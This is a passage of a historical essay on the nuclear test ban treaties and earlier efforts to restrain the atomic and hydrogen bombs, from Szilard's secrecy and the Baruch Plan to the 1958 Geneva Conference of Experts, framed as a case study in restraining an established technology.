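# The nuclear test ban treaties as restraint on an established technology

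## What nuclear tests are for and what the treaties limited

The nuclear test ban treaties restrict the explosive testing of nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a ban in 1958, thirteen years after the first atomic explosion. The first treaty, signed in 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Two treaties signed in the 1970s limited the size of underground explosions. The last, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect because nine of the states that must ratify it have either not done so or withdrawn their ratification.

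The states that opened the test ban talks already had nuclear weapons, laboratories, factories and test ranges, and their war plans relied on the weapons. The treaties therefore bear on the question of what restraint can still achieve once a technology works and powerful states depend on it. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently turned to the test bans for the same reason.

States conduct explosive nuclear tests to learn whether and how a design works. In each test, they set off a nuclear device so that it releases energy in a self-sustaining chain reaction. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, maintained by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, lists 2,056 such tests by eight states between 1945 and 2017.

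| State | Tests | Atmospheric | Underground | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 215 | 815 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 219 | 496 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 50 | 160 | 1960 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 21 | 24 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 23 | 22 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |
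| Total | 2,056 | 528 | 1,528 | | |

Other lists differ slightly, mostly because of counting rules. The Arms Control Association treats simultaneous explosions as one test, so it counts Pakistan's five detonations on 28 May 1998 as one. It also leaves out the "Vela incident", a suspected test in 1979, because no government has officially determined that it was a test. Independent experts think Israel probably carried it out with South African cooperation.

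### Two kinds of bomb

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies away. With enough material packed closely enough (a critical mass), each split causes more than one further split, and the reaction grows until the bomb blows itself apart, all in about a millionth of a second. The designer has to bring the material together before that happens. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, like a gun. The Nagasaki bomb used chemical explosives arranged around a plutonium core to squeeze it inward, a method called implosion.

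A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, adds fusion, the joining of light atoms. Fusion needs extreme heat and pressure, which a fission explosion supplies, so the weapon has two stages. A fission bomb, the primary, goes off first, and its radiation compresses and ignites a separate package of fusion fuel, the secondary. Modern primaries are usually "boosted" with a little fusion fuel, which produces extra neutrons and makes the fission more efficient. Boosting lets designers get the same explosion from a smaller and lighter device.

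Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, in tons, kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 20. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, reached 15 megatons, more than a thousand times the Hiroshima yield. The largest nuclear explosion, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, reached an estimated 50 megatons, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. The 150-kiloton cap of the 1970s still allowed underground tests with eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

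### What designers learn, and what they can do without

A new nuclear state tests first to find out whether its bomb explodes. Tests also let designers compare the measured yield with the yield they predicted, and a gap between the two shows that they have misunderstood something about the explosion. A small error can matter greatly in a two-stage weapon, because a primary whose yield is too low may fail to ignite the secondary, which is meant to produce most of the weapon's yield. According to the reference entry *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, states with established arsenals have also tested to prove smaller, lighter designs that fit on missiles and to check that ageing bombs would still explode.

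Some nuclear tests check whether a bomb is safe in an accident. A fire or a plane crash might detonate the bomb's chemical explosives, and designers need to know that this would not cause a nuclear explosion. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, classes 33 of the 194 tests that the United States conducted from 1945 through 1958 as safety experiments and the other 161 as related to weapons or their effects, meaning damage to things other than the bomb. The United States tested the effects on its Navy's ships in 1946, and in 1955 it set off a single explosion 600 metres deep in the ocean to find out how vulnerable submarines were.

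A state can build a crude nuclear bomb without a nuclear test. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) notes that the Hiroshima bomb had never had one. Its gun design was simple enough for its makers to trust it untested. South Africa later built six lighter gun-type bombs, also without a nuclear test, and dismantled them when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons.

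Implosion is harder, and the United States did test that design, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, before dropping it on Nagasaki. But enough information has since become public that, in the Academy's judgement, a technically competent state could now reproduce the Nagasaki device "with some confidence" without a full-scale test, although its yield would be somewhat uncertain.

The Hiroshima bomb weighed some 8,000 pounds and the Nagasaki bomb 9,000, or about four tonnes, which is too heavy for the Scud, a common short-range missile that carries one tonne. A state with only such bombs can deliver them by aircraft, ship or truck. The National Academy of Sciences thought a state could build an implosion bomb of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds without testing it, though with less confidence that it would work. But the Academy expected India and Pakistan, which had tested only a few times, to need more test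 explosions to perfect boosted and thermonuclear weapons.

A test ban limits even experienced nuclear states. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that, under a ban, a state can confidently deploy only weapons within the range of designs it has already tested. The French government, for example, said in 2008 that it could not guarantee identical replacements for its ageing air-launched warheads without testing. It instead chose a "robust" design whose concept it had validated in its last series of explosions, in 1995.

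This evidence weakens the claim in the United Nations account, whose text comes from the CTBT's own organisation, that the treaty makes it "almost impossible" for states without nuclear weapons to develop them. The claim is hard to reconcile with the South African bombs, or with Israel, which has a nuclear arsenal and no publicly confirmed test. The account's other claim, that a ban makes it almost impossible for nuclear states to field new or more advanced weapons, is more plausible, provided "new" means designs outside their test experience. A test ban is a weak barrier to a first, heavy bomb and a much stronger one to a compact thermonuclear warhead. It also favours the states that tested most before it began. In 2002 the Academy thought that other countries would probably gain more from further tests than the United States, which had already conducted over a thousand.

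### Where states tested, and what escaped

States have exploded bombs on towers, on barges, under balloons, down shafts, in tunnels and on rockets. Four settings matter for the treaties, because a test in each releases different things beyond the test site.

An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris on the wind. If the fireball touches the ground, it also sucks up soil, which falls back as fallout. The heaviest fallout lands downwind within hours or days. The Bravo test contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen on a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Such fallout made testing a public issue in the 1950s.

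Countries carried out few underwater tests. An underwater explosion near the surface throws out large amounts of radioactive water and steam, which contaminate nearby ships and coasts. A test in space lifts no soil or water, but it releases a burst of radiation and charged particles. The Earth's magnetic field can trap some of these particles, which then damage satellites.

About three-quarters of all nuclear tests were underground. When the surrounding rock contains the explosion, almost no radioactivity escapes, and the test is detectable mainly by its seismic wave, which observers far away can use to estimate the yield. Many underground tests "vented", according to the Arms Control Association, meaning the rock failed to contain them, which can release considerable radioactive debris into the air. Even so, underground tests released far less radioactivity than open-air explosions, so the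 nuclear powers could stop spreading fallout and still learn most of what they had learned from testing. The United States had tried the method by September 1957, when it fired a small device named Rainier inside a Nevada mountain.

### Testing, possession and use

Governments can limit who may have a weapon, how many they may have, or when they may use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limits which states may have nuclear weapons. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. A pledge never to strike first limits use. The test bans restrict only testing, which is one activity in the development and upkeep of a weapon, so a state can obey all of them while building as many warheads of a proven type as it can afford.

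The United States stopped testing from November 1958 until September 1961 but kept building warheads. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), the U.S. stockpile grew from 7,345 warheads in 1958 to 18,638 in 1960. The published production figures cover only weapon types since retired. For those types, production was highest in 1959 and 1960, with more than 7,000 warheads built each year.

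The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* distinguishes between the quantity and quality of weapons. Treaties like New START cap numbers, while testing affects performance, reliability, safety and yield. This distinction is roughly right, but designers can improve some things without a nuclear explosion. They can run computer models, build new missiles and conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives shock a piece of plutonium or uranium that never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. None of the test ban treaties forbids these activities.

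A moratorium is a declared halt to testing, which a government can end by announcement. A treaty requires more and takes effect in steps. A government that signs a treaty endorses the text and accepts a duty not to defeat its purpose. It gives formal consent to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a domestic vote; in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must agree. The treaty enters into force, becoming binding law, only after the states named in its text have ratified it.

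The 1963 treaty needed ratification by three countries to enter into force, which took about two months. The CTBT needs ratification by 44 named countries. Kimball (2025) explains in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that signatories must already respect the treaty's central purpose, but they cannot order the short-notice inspections it provides for until it enters into force. Those inspections are part of verification, which is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

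### What "established" meant

The chronology below gives, for each date, the number of tests conducted and warheads in existence by the end of that year. The test totals are sums of the yearly figures in the *Tally*. The American warhead counts through 1996 are official, taken from the 1993 release for the first two rows and from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) for 1963 to 1996. The world totals from 1958 to 1996 are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, in a table that CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, reposted as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. These estimates use American figures that differ somewhat from the official ones, so subtracting the American column from the world column gives only a rough count of other countries' warheads. For January 2026, the world figure comes from Kristensen and Korda's *World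 nuclear forces* (2026), and the American figure comes from the matching country table by SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute.

| Year | Event | Tests to date | US warheads | World warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1958 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain begin a moratorium | 298 | 7,345 | about 10,700 |
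| 1963 | Treaty against tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space | 600 | 28,133 | about 34,000 |
| 1974 | The superpowers agree to cap underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons | 1,281 | 28,537 | about 47,000 |
| 1976 | They extend the cap to explosions for civil purposes | 1,376 | 25,914 | about 47,500 |
| 1996 | The CTBT, against all nuclear explosions, opens for signature | 2,046 | 11,011 | about 37,200 |
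| 2026 | The CTBT has 188 signatures and is still not in force | 2,056 | about 3,700 | about 9,700 |

The 2026 figures cover military stockpiles. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the world total to about 12,200.

About seven in ten nuclear tests took place after 1963, the year of the first treaty, and the American stockpile did not peak until 1967, at 31,255 warheads. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world peak at more than 70,000 warheads, in 1986. Testing dwindled only in the 1990s. The *Tally* has ten entries since the CTBT opened for signature, all for tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

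An established technology is one that works, that states already possess and rely on, and that has institutions and budgets behind it. By 1958 nuclear weapons fit that description in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Trying to limit a technology at that stage is late restraint. Early restraint comes before the technology works, or before anyone has deployed it. The 1946 proposal falls between the two. The atomic bomb had already destroyed two cities, but only the United States could make atomic bombs. It had nine, and the hydrogen bomb did not yet exist.

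## Attempts to stop the atomic and hydrogen bombs before they were built

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began trying to control the atomic bomb more than ten years before one existed. In 1933 he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if its nuclei released two neutrons for each one they absorbed. By 1934 he had patented the idea and foreseen its use in explosives. He offered it to the British military as a secret patent, and they had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI. At that time, nobody knew whether any element could sustain such a reaction.

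A patent is an odd way to keep a secret because it normally publishes the invention. Katja Grace raised this with a historian of nuclear secrecy in her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, part of a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Her conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015). She could not establish whether Szilard wanted to hide the chain reaction or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither.

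Szilard tried again after the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938. Physicists needed to know whether a splitting nucleus released enough spare neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard, by then in New York, asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their answers, because German scientists would read them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and his group published its neutron measurements in the spring of 1939. The group would have given up credit for a major discovery by staying silent, with no assurance that its rivals would also hold back their results.

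Szilard kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to do the same, but the effort largely broke down when Joliot-Curie published, and several governments then started weapons programmes. American physicists revived the secrecy in 1940. One result they withheld was that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists, relying on a poorer measurement, chose heavy water, which was far scarcer. Grace thinks that Szilard probably slowed the German project, judged by the odds at the time, but that Germany fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

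Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, and he was willing to see the United States build it first. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a weapon was feasible.

### An international owner for uranium

After Hiroshima every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, so secrecy could only delay the next country to build one. In early 1946 the American official Dean Acheson led a committee to look for a better approach than secrecy. Its technical advisers, under David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Most of the ideas in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, came from Oppenheimer.

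The advisers did not believe that inspection alone could work. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors in a government-owned plant have to judge what the government intends. The advisers proposed to take the dangerous plants away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. It would run the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, and it would license countries to do safer work, such as research with small quantities.

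This simplified the inspector's job. No state could lawfully run its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, so any that an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the ones in its territory, but everyone would know at once, and other countries would have plants too. The advisers also relied partly on "denaturing", or adulterating uranium or plutonium to make it hard to use in a bomb. They overestimated how well that would work, especially for plutonium.

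The United States would first have shared some theoretical knowledge while the authority surveyed the world's ores. The authority would then have taken over mines and plants in stages, and the United States would have given up its bombs last, once the controls were in place. A Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the plan describes its enforcement as based on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators.

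President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Baruch wanted any state that broke the agreement to face certain punishment, which no state could veto. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could block such punishment. Acheson thought the new clause pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Soviet diplomats took it to mean that a council with a pro-American majority could vote to punish their country.

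Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then deal with control. Each government was asking the other to go first. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Soviet complaint as being asked to accept intrusive inspection in exchange for a "pinky promise" of later American disarmament.

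The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and the American plan would have ended that programme. Foreign officials would have run mines and plants inside a closed country. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would have kept a knowledge of bomb-making that Soviet scientists lacked. The United States also kept testing, exploding two bombs at Bikini in July, within weeks of Baruch's speech. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Talks dragged on until the first Soviet test in 1949.

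The United States would have given up its monopoly on the bomb, but nobody knew how long that monopoly would otherwise last. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, while many scientists guessed about five. Americans who accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry into an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years after Baruch's speech.

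Remarkably, the American government officially proposed to hand its most powerful weapon, and the industry behind it, to an international body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other technologies. They wrote that people took such radical ideas seriously because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was a sense of crisis in international politics (BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints the passage). The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone the danger.

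The broad support for international control was weaker than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe call it "tenuous and cynical". A government could endorse international control expecting the other side to refuse and take the blame. Most historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan, given the bomb programme he had already ordered. A more limited agreement might have had a better chance. An essay in the New York Review of Books on missed opportunities of the period notes that American leaders never seriously considered letting the Soviets make bombs while limiting numbers and uses on both sides.

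### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

The Soviet test set off a secret argument in Washington over whether to answer it with a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, wanted an effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, for their opinion.

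The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Nobody yet had a workable design. The fuel was to be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with some tritium, a still heavier and much scarcer form, to help it ignite. Calculation could not settle whether a fission bomb would ignite the fuel, so the designers would need a full test, and perhaps many. If they succeeded, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

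The committee's majority expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because a blast spreads through a volume. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the yield, so the area grows as the two-thirds power of the yield. Multiplying the yield by 1,000 multiplies the area by about 100. A force of ordinary atomic bombs could therefore do comparable damage to a country's cities if enough aircraft got through. The committee recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and on boosted weapons, and studies of how to produce more bomb material. In effect, it was offering another way to get much of what the Super would provide.

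All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce it. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that fallout from a few large ones might have global effects. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They also hoped that by forgoing the weapon, the United States could set an example that would limit the totality of war.

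The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They condemned the weapon at least as strongly as the majority did, but made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They wrote that the president should declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect another power's test without inspectors.

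The commissioners split three to two. *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum sent in November, began with the points on which all five agreed. They thought the Soviet Union could probably develop a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States, and that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. They also agreed that hydrogen bombs might add little to American retaliatory power by 1956, and that the United States might be more exposed to them than the Soviet Union, since a ship could carry one of unlimited size into a harbour.

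Lilienthal and two colleagues recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb for the time being. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean disagreed. He thought a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on Moscow. But he and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to build the bomb only if that failed.

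Acheson, now Secretary of State, could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. According to McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect it. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman made his decision in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when his advisers nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

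Truman (1950) then ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and told it to release no more official information without his approval. In his public announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he committed the country to continue all its atomic weapons work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The same day he ordered a wider review of American strategy. Lilienthal had hoped such a review would come first and delay the bomb. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which became the standard argument for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the bomb.

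Some opponents later worked on the weapon. Fermi did calculations on it at Los Alamos that summer, one of many changes of position in the period that Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* examines. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote to Dean two weeks after Truman's announcement that he still thought building the bomb was morally wrong and unwise. Bethe too later helped design it.

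Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' later tests and concluded, according to Bundy, that the United States could have done nothing on the hydrogen bomb until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still matched the Soviet programme afterwards. Its stock of fission bombs would have protected it in the meantime. By the Energy Department's count, it had 170 warheads at the end of 1949, when the Soviet Union had barely begun to make its own. Bundy accepted the technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had tested first.

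Bundy thought that Truman had answered his advisers' question correctly, but that they had asked him the wrong one. They could have suggested a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests, which is close to what Fermi and Rabi wanted. Bundy slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody presented the president with an alternative, because the commissioners' memorandum mentioned the Fermi-Rabi condition in one sentence and set out Dean's plan for a secret approach to Moscow. But nobody turned either idea into a draft agreement, and Bundy found no sign that Acheson ever studied Fermi and Rabi's.

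### The 1952 proposal never to hold a first test

Two years later the hydrogen bomb was much closer. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, at Los Alamos, had worked out how to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. The laboratory planned to test the idea in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 with a device code-named Mike. Mike weighed about 80 tons, far too heavy for a usable weapon, but if the test succeeded, officials expected to have hydrogen bombs in the stockpile about 18 months later.

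In the spring of 1952 Acheson's State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War. The *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. Americans could then check Soviet compliance without inspecting Soviet territory. Bush called this an illustration, not a firm proposal.

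Bush argued that neither country could count on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, so a state that kept its promise not to test would not have a reliable weapon. He also argued that an explosion that large would send radioactive debris across borders, where the other side could collect it. American aircraft had already collected debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Diplomats later called such monitoring from outside a country "national technical means". Bush's proposal needed only air samples from outside Soviet territory, whereas the Baruch Plan had needed an international body with access to every uranium mine.

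Each country could have gone on designing and even building a device in secret without the monitoring detecting it, ready to fire the device on the day it abandoned the promise. The negotiators would also have had to agree on what counted as a thermonuclear test. The United States had already burned a small amount of fusion fuel in a test in May 1951, and the Soviet device of August 1953 drew most of its energy from fission.

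John Ferguson, a State Department planner, raised a diplomatic objection at the meeting. The United States had been insisting that disclosure and verification come before any disarmament. If it now offered an agreement without inspectors, other governments might conclude that inspectors were unnecessary. His objection rested on the American position from the 1946 talks, although the new proposal did not have the same verification problem.

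The panel then argued for postponing Mike, in a memorandum that appears in the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*. Its members wanted the next president, who would be elected three days after the planned test, to decide whether to seek an agreement first. They saw the test as a point of no return, because a promise never to hold a first test would mean nothing once the United States had held one. Bush took the case privately to Acheson.

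In theory, the bargain favoured the United States, which had 841 warheads at the end of 1952 against perhaps 50 Soviet ones, since both countries would have stayed with fission weapons. But American laboratories would have had to give up a device that was almost ready, and the air force would have lost the much larger bombs it wanted. The Soviet Union was less than a year from its own thermonuclear test, and its leaders would have given up a way to offset the American lead in numbers.

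There is little evidence that Stalin would have agreed to a test ban. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was writing about the choice of 1949, but nothing suggests that Stalin had softened by 1952. Bundy argued only that a ban was worth exploring, not that Stalin would have accepted one. He was also writing about events he had taken part in as the panel's secretary. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) shows him circulating its minutes. The best argument for delay is that Stalin died in March 1953, so a postponed test would have left the question to his successors, but nobody could have made that argument at the time.

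The Mike test went ahead mainly because nobody with power wanted to stop it. Bundy writes that nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement, and that Acheson thought the project's technical success and political support had made it unstoppable. Some officials suggested waiting until after the election, but Truman disliked letting politics affect national security. The Defense Department was pushing to intensify the program. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*, under the heading "Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program", called recent thermonuclear developments so significant that the government should re-evaluate its effort.

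The panel could not appeal to the public either, because its work was secret. In September its members were unsure whether to write a report, partly because they feared a journalist would get hold of it, according to a note for Acheson in the Truman Library (1952). The State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) shows that officials were anxious not to appear to suppress the panel's report, but were confident that the United States already held an unusually favourable position in the disarmament talks. Bethe also opposed the test in a private letter.

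Mike exploded on schedule at Enewetak, in the Marshall Islands, with a yield of 10.4 megatons, about 800 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Bush and Oppenheimer had also warned Acheson that Soviet scientists would learn a lot from the debris. According to research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the fallout may have revealed that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression, which was the secret of the design. Soviet weapon scientists later denied learning anything useful from Mike's debris. But the United States gave British scientists debris from a 1955 Soviet test, and they worked out the key to the hydrogen bomb from it.

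## The halt in testing from 1958 to 1961

### Fallout as a political cause

After the first hydrogen bombs, testing became routine. Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958 in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified records published by the National Security Archive. In 1952, Bush's panel had hoped to prevent a first thermonuclear test, but that was no longer possible. The new demand to stop testing came from people worried about radioactive fallout.

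The halt grew out of the Bravo test of 1954. The testers expected about 8 megatons and got 15. A military analysis that May found that such an explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. The crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* fell ill, and one man died. Radiation certainly played some part in his death. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan later that year.

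Strontium-90 also worried people who lived far from such heavy fallout. It forms when uranium or plutonium splits, and large explosions throw it high enough to spread around the world. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

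The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if atmospheric testing continued. Edward Teller, by now the leading scientific opponent of a test ban, answered that smoking shortened lives far more. Both could be right, because a tiny risk to each person adds up to many deaths across a population. In 2001 two American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 people in the United States, about one in 15,000 Americans alive at the time.

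Governments faced pressure from several sources to stop testing. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, called for a test ban. Survivors of Hiroshima travelled to the United States for treatment and drew wide publicity. American officials worried about opinion in Japan, an ally, and in India, which led the neutral countries on the issue.

Weapons scientists could meet much of this objection without giving up testing. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founder of the Livermore laboratory, promoted a "95% clean" hydrogen bomb, but early tests of "clean" designs produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima bomb. Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's test programme, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Underground testing worked better. The Rainier test of September 1957 released no fallout, so the United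 States had a substitute for atmospheric tests a year before the test ban talks began.

### A divided administration

President Eisenhower was interested in a halt from early on. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. He and senior Pentagon officials argued that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them, and the question went unresolved for almost four years.

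After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed James Killian of MIT as his science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave scientists outside the weapons programme a say in policy. One member, Hans Bethe, who had privately opposed the Mike test, led a study of a test ban with officials from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the CIA. In March 1958 the group reported that it expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weapon weight classes by the end of the year. A halt would preserve that lead, which further testing by both sides would erode. Strauss had cited the same lead as his reason to continue testing.

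Bethe's group also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban, except at small yields. Such a system would have been far more capable than the one the United States had at the time. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* put the existing system's chance of detecting an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more at 90 to 100 percent, but the system could not identify the explosion as nuclear. Teller pointed out that the group had ignored deliberate attempts to hide a test.

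On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was about to begin 35 tests in the Pacific. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, asked colleagues whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". State Department analysts thought Soviet leaders had a real interest in a ban, because it would help keep other countries from getting the bomb and require little sacrifice from the Soviet Union.

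Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), this appealed because supporters and opponents of a ban inside his administration could both agree to a technical meeting. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter, then gave in. Eisenhower had written to him that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales write that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow the meeting. American officials meant only that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

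### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries. The physicist James Fisk led the American delegation, which included one supporter of a ban, Robert Bacher, and one opponent, Lawrence. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account released by the CIA, that Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree in advance that testing would end if the conference succeeded. They gave up after asking for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions from Moscow.

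The experts then worked through the ways to detect a test and agreed on what each could do.

| Method | What instruments pick up | Agreed capability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in air or water | One-kiloton explosions in the air up to 30 km high, perhaps 50; small ocean explosions up to 10,000 km away | Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can give similar signals |
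| Radioactive debris | Particles caught at ground posts or by aircraft | One-kiloton explosions up to 10 km high, within 5 to 20 days on the ground or 2 to 5 days by air | Deep underground tests release almost none |
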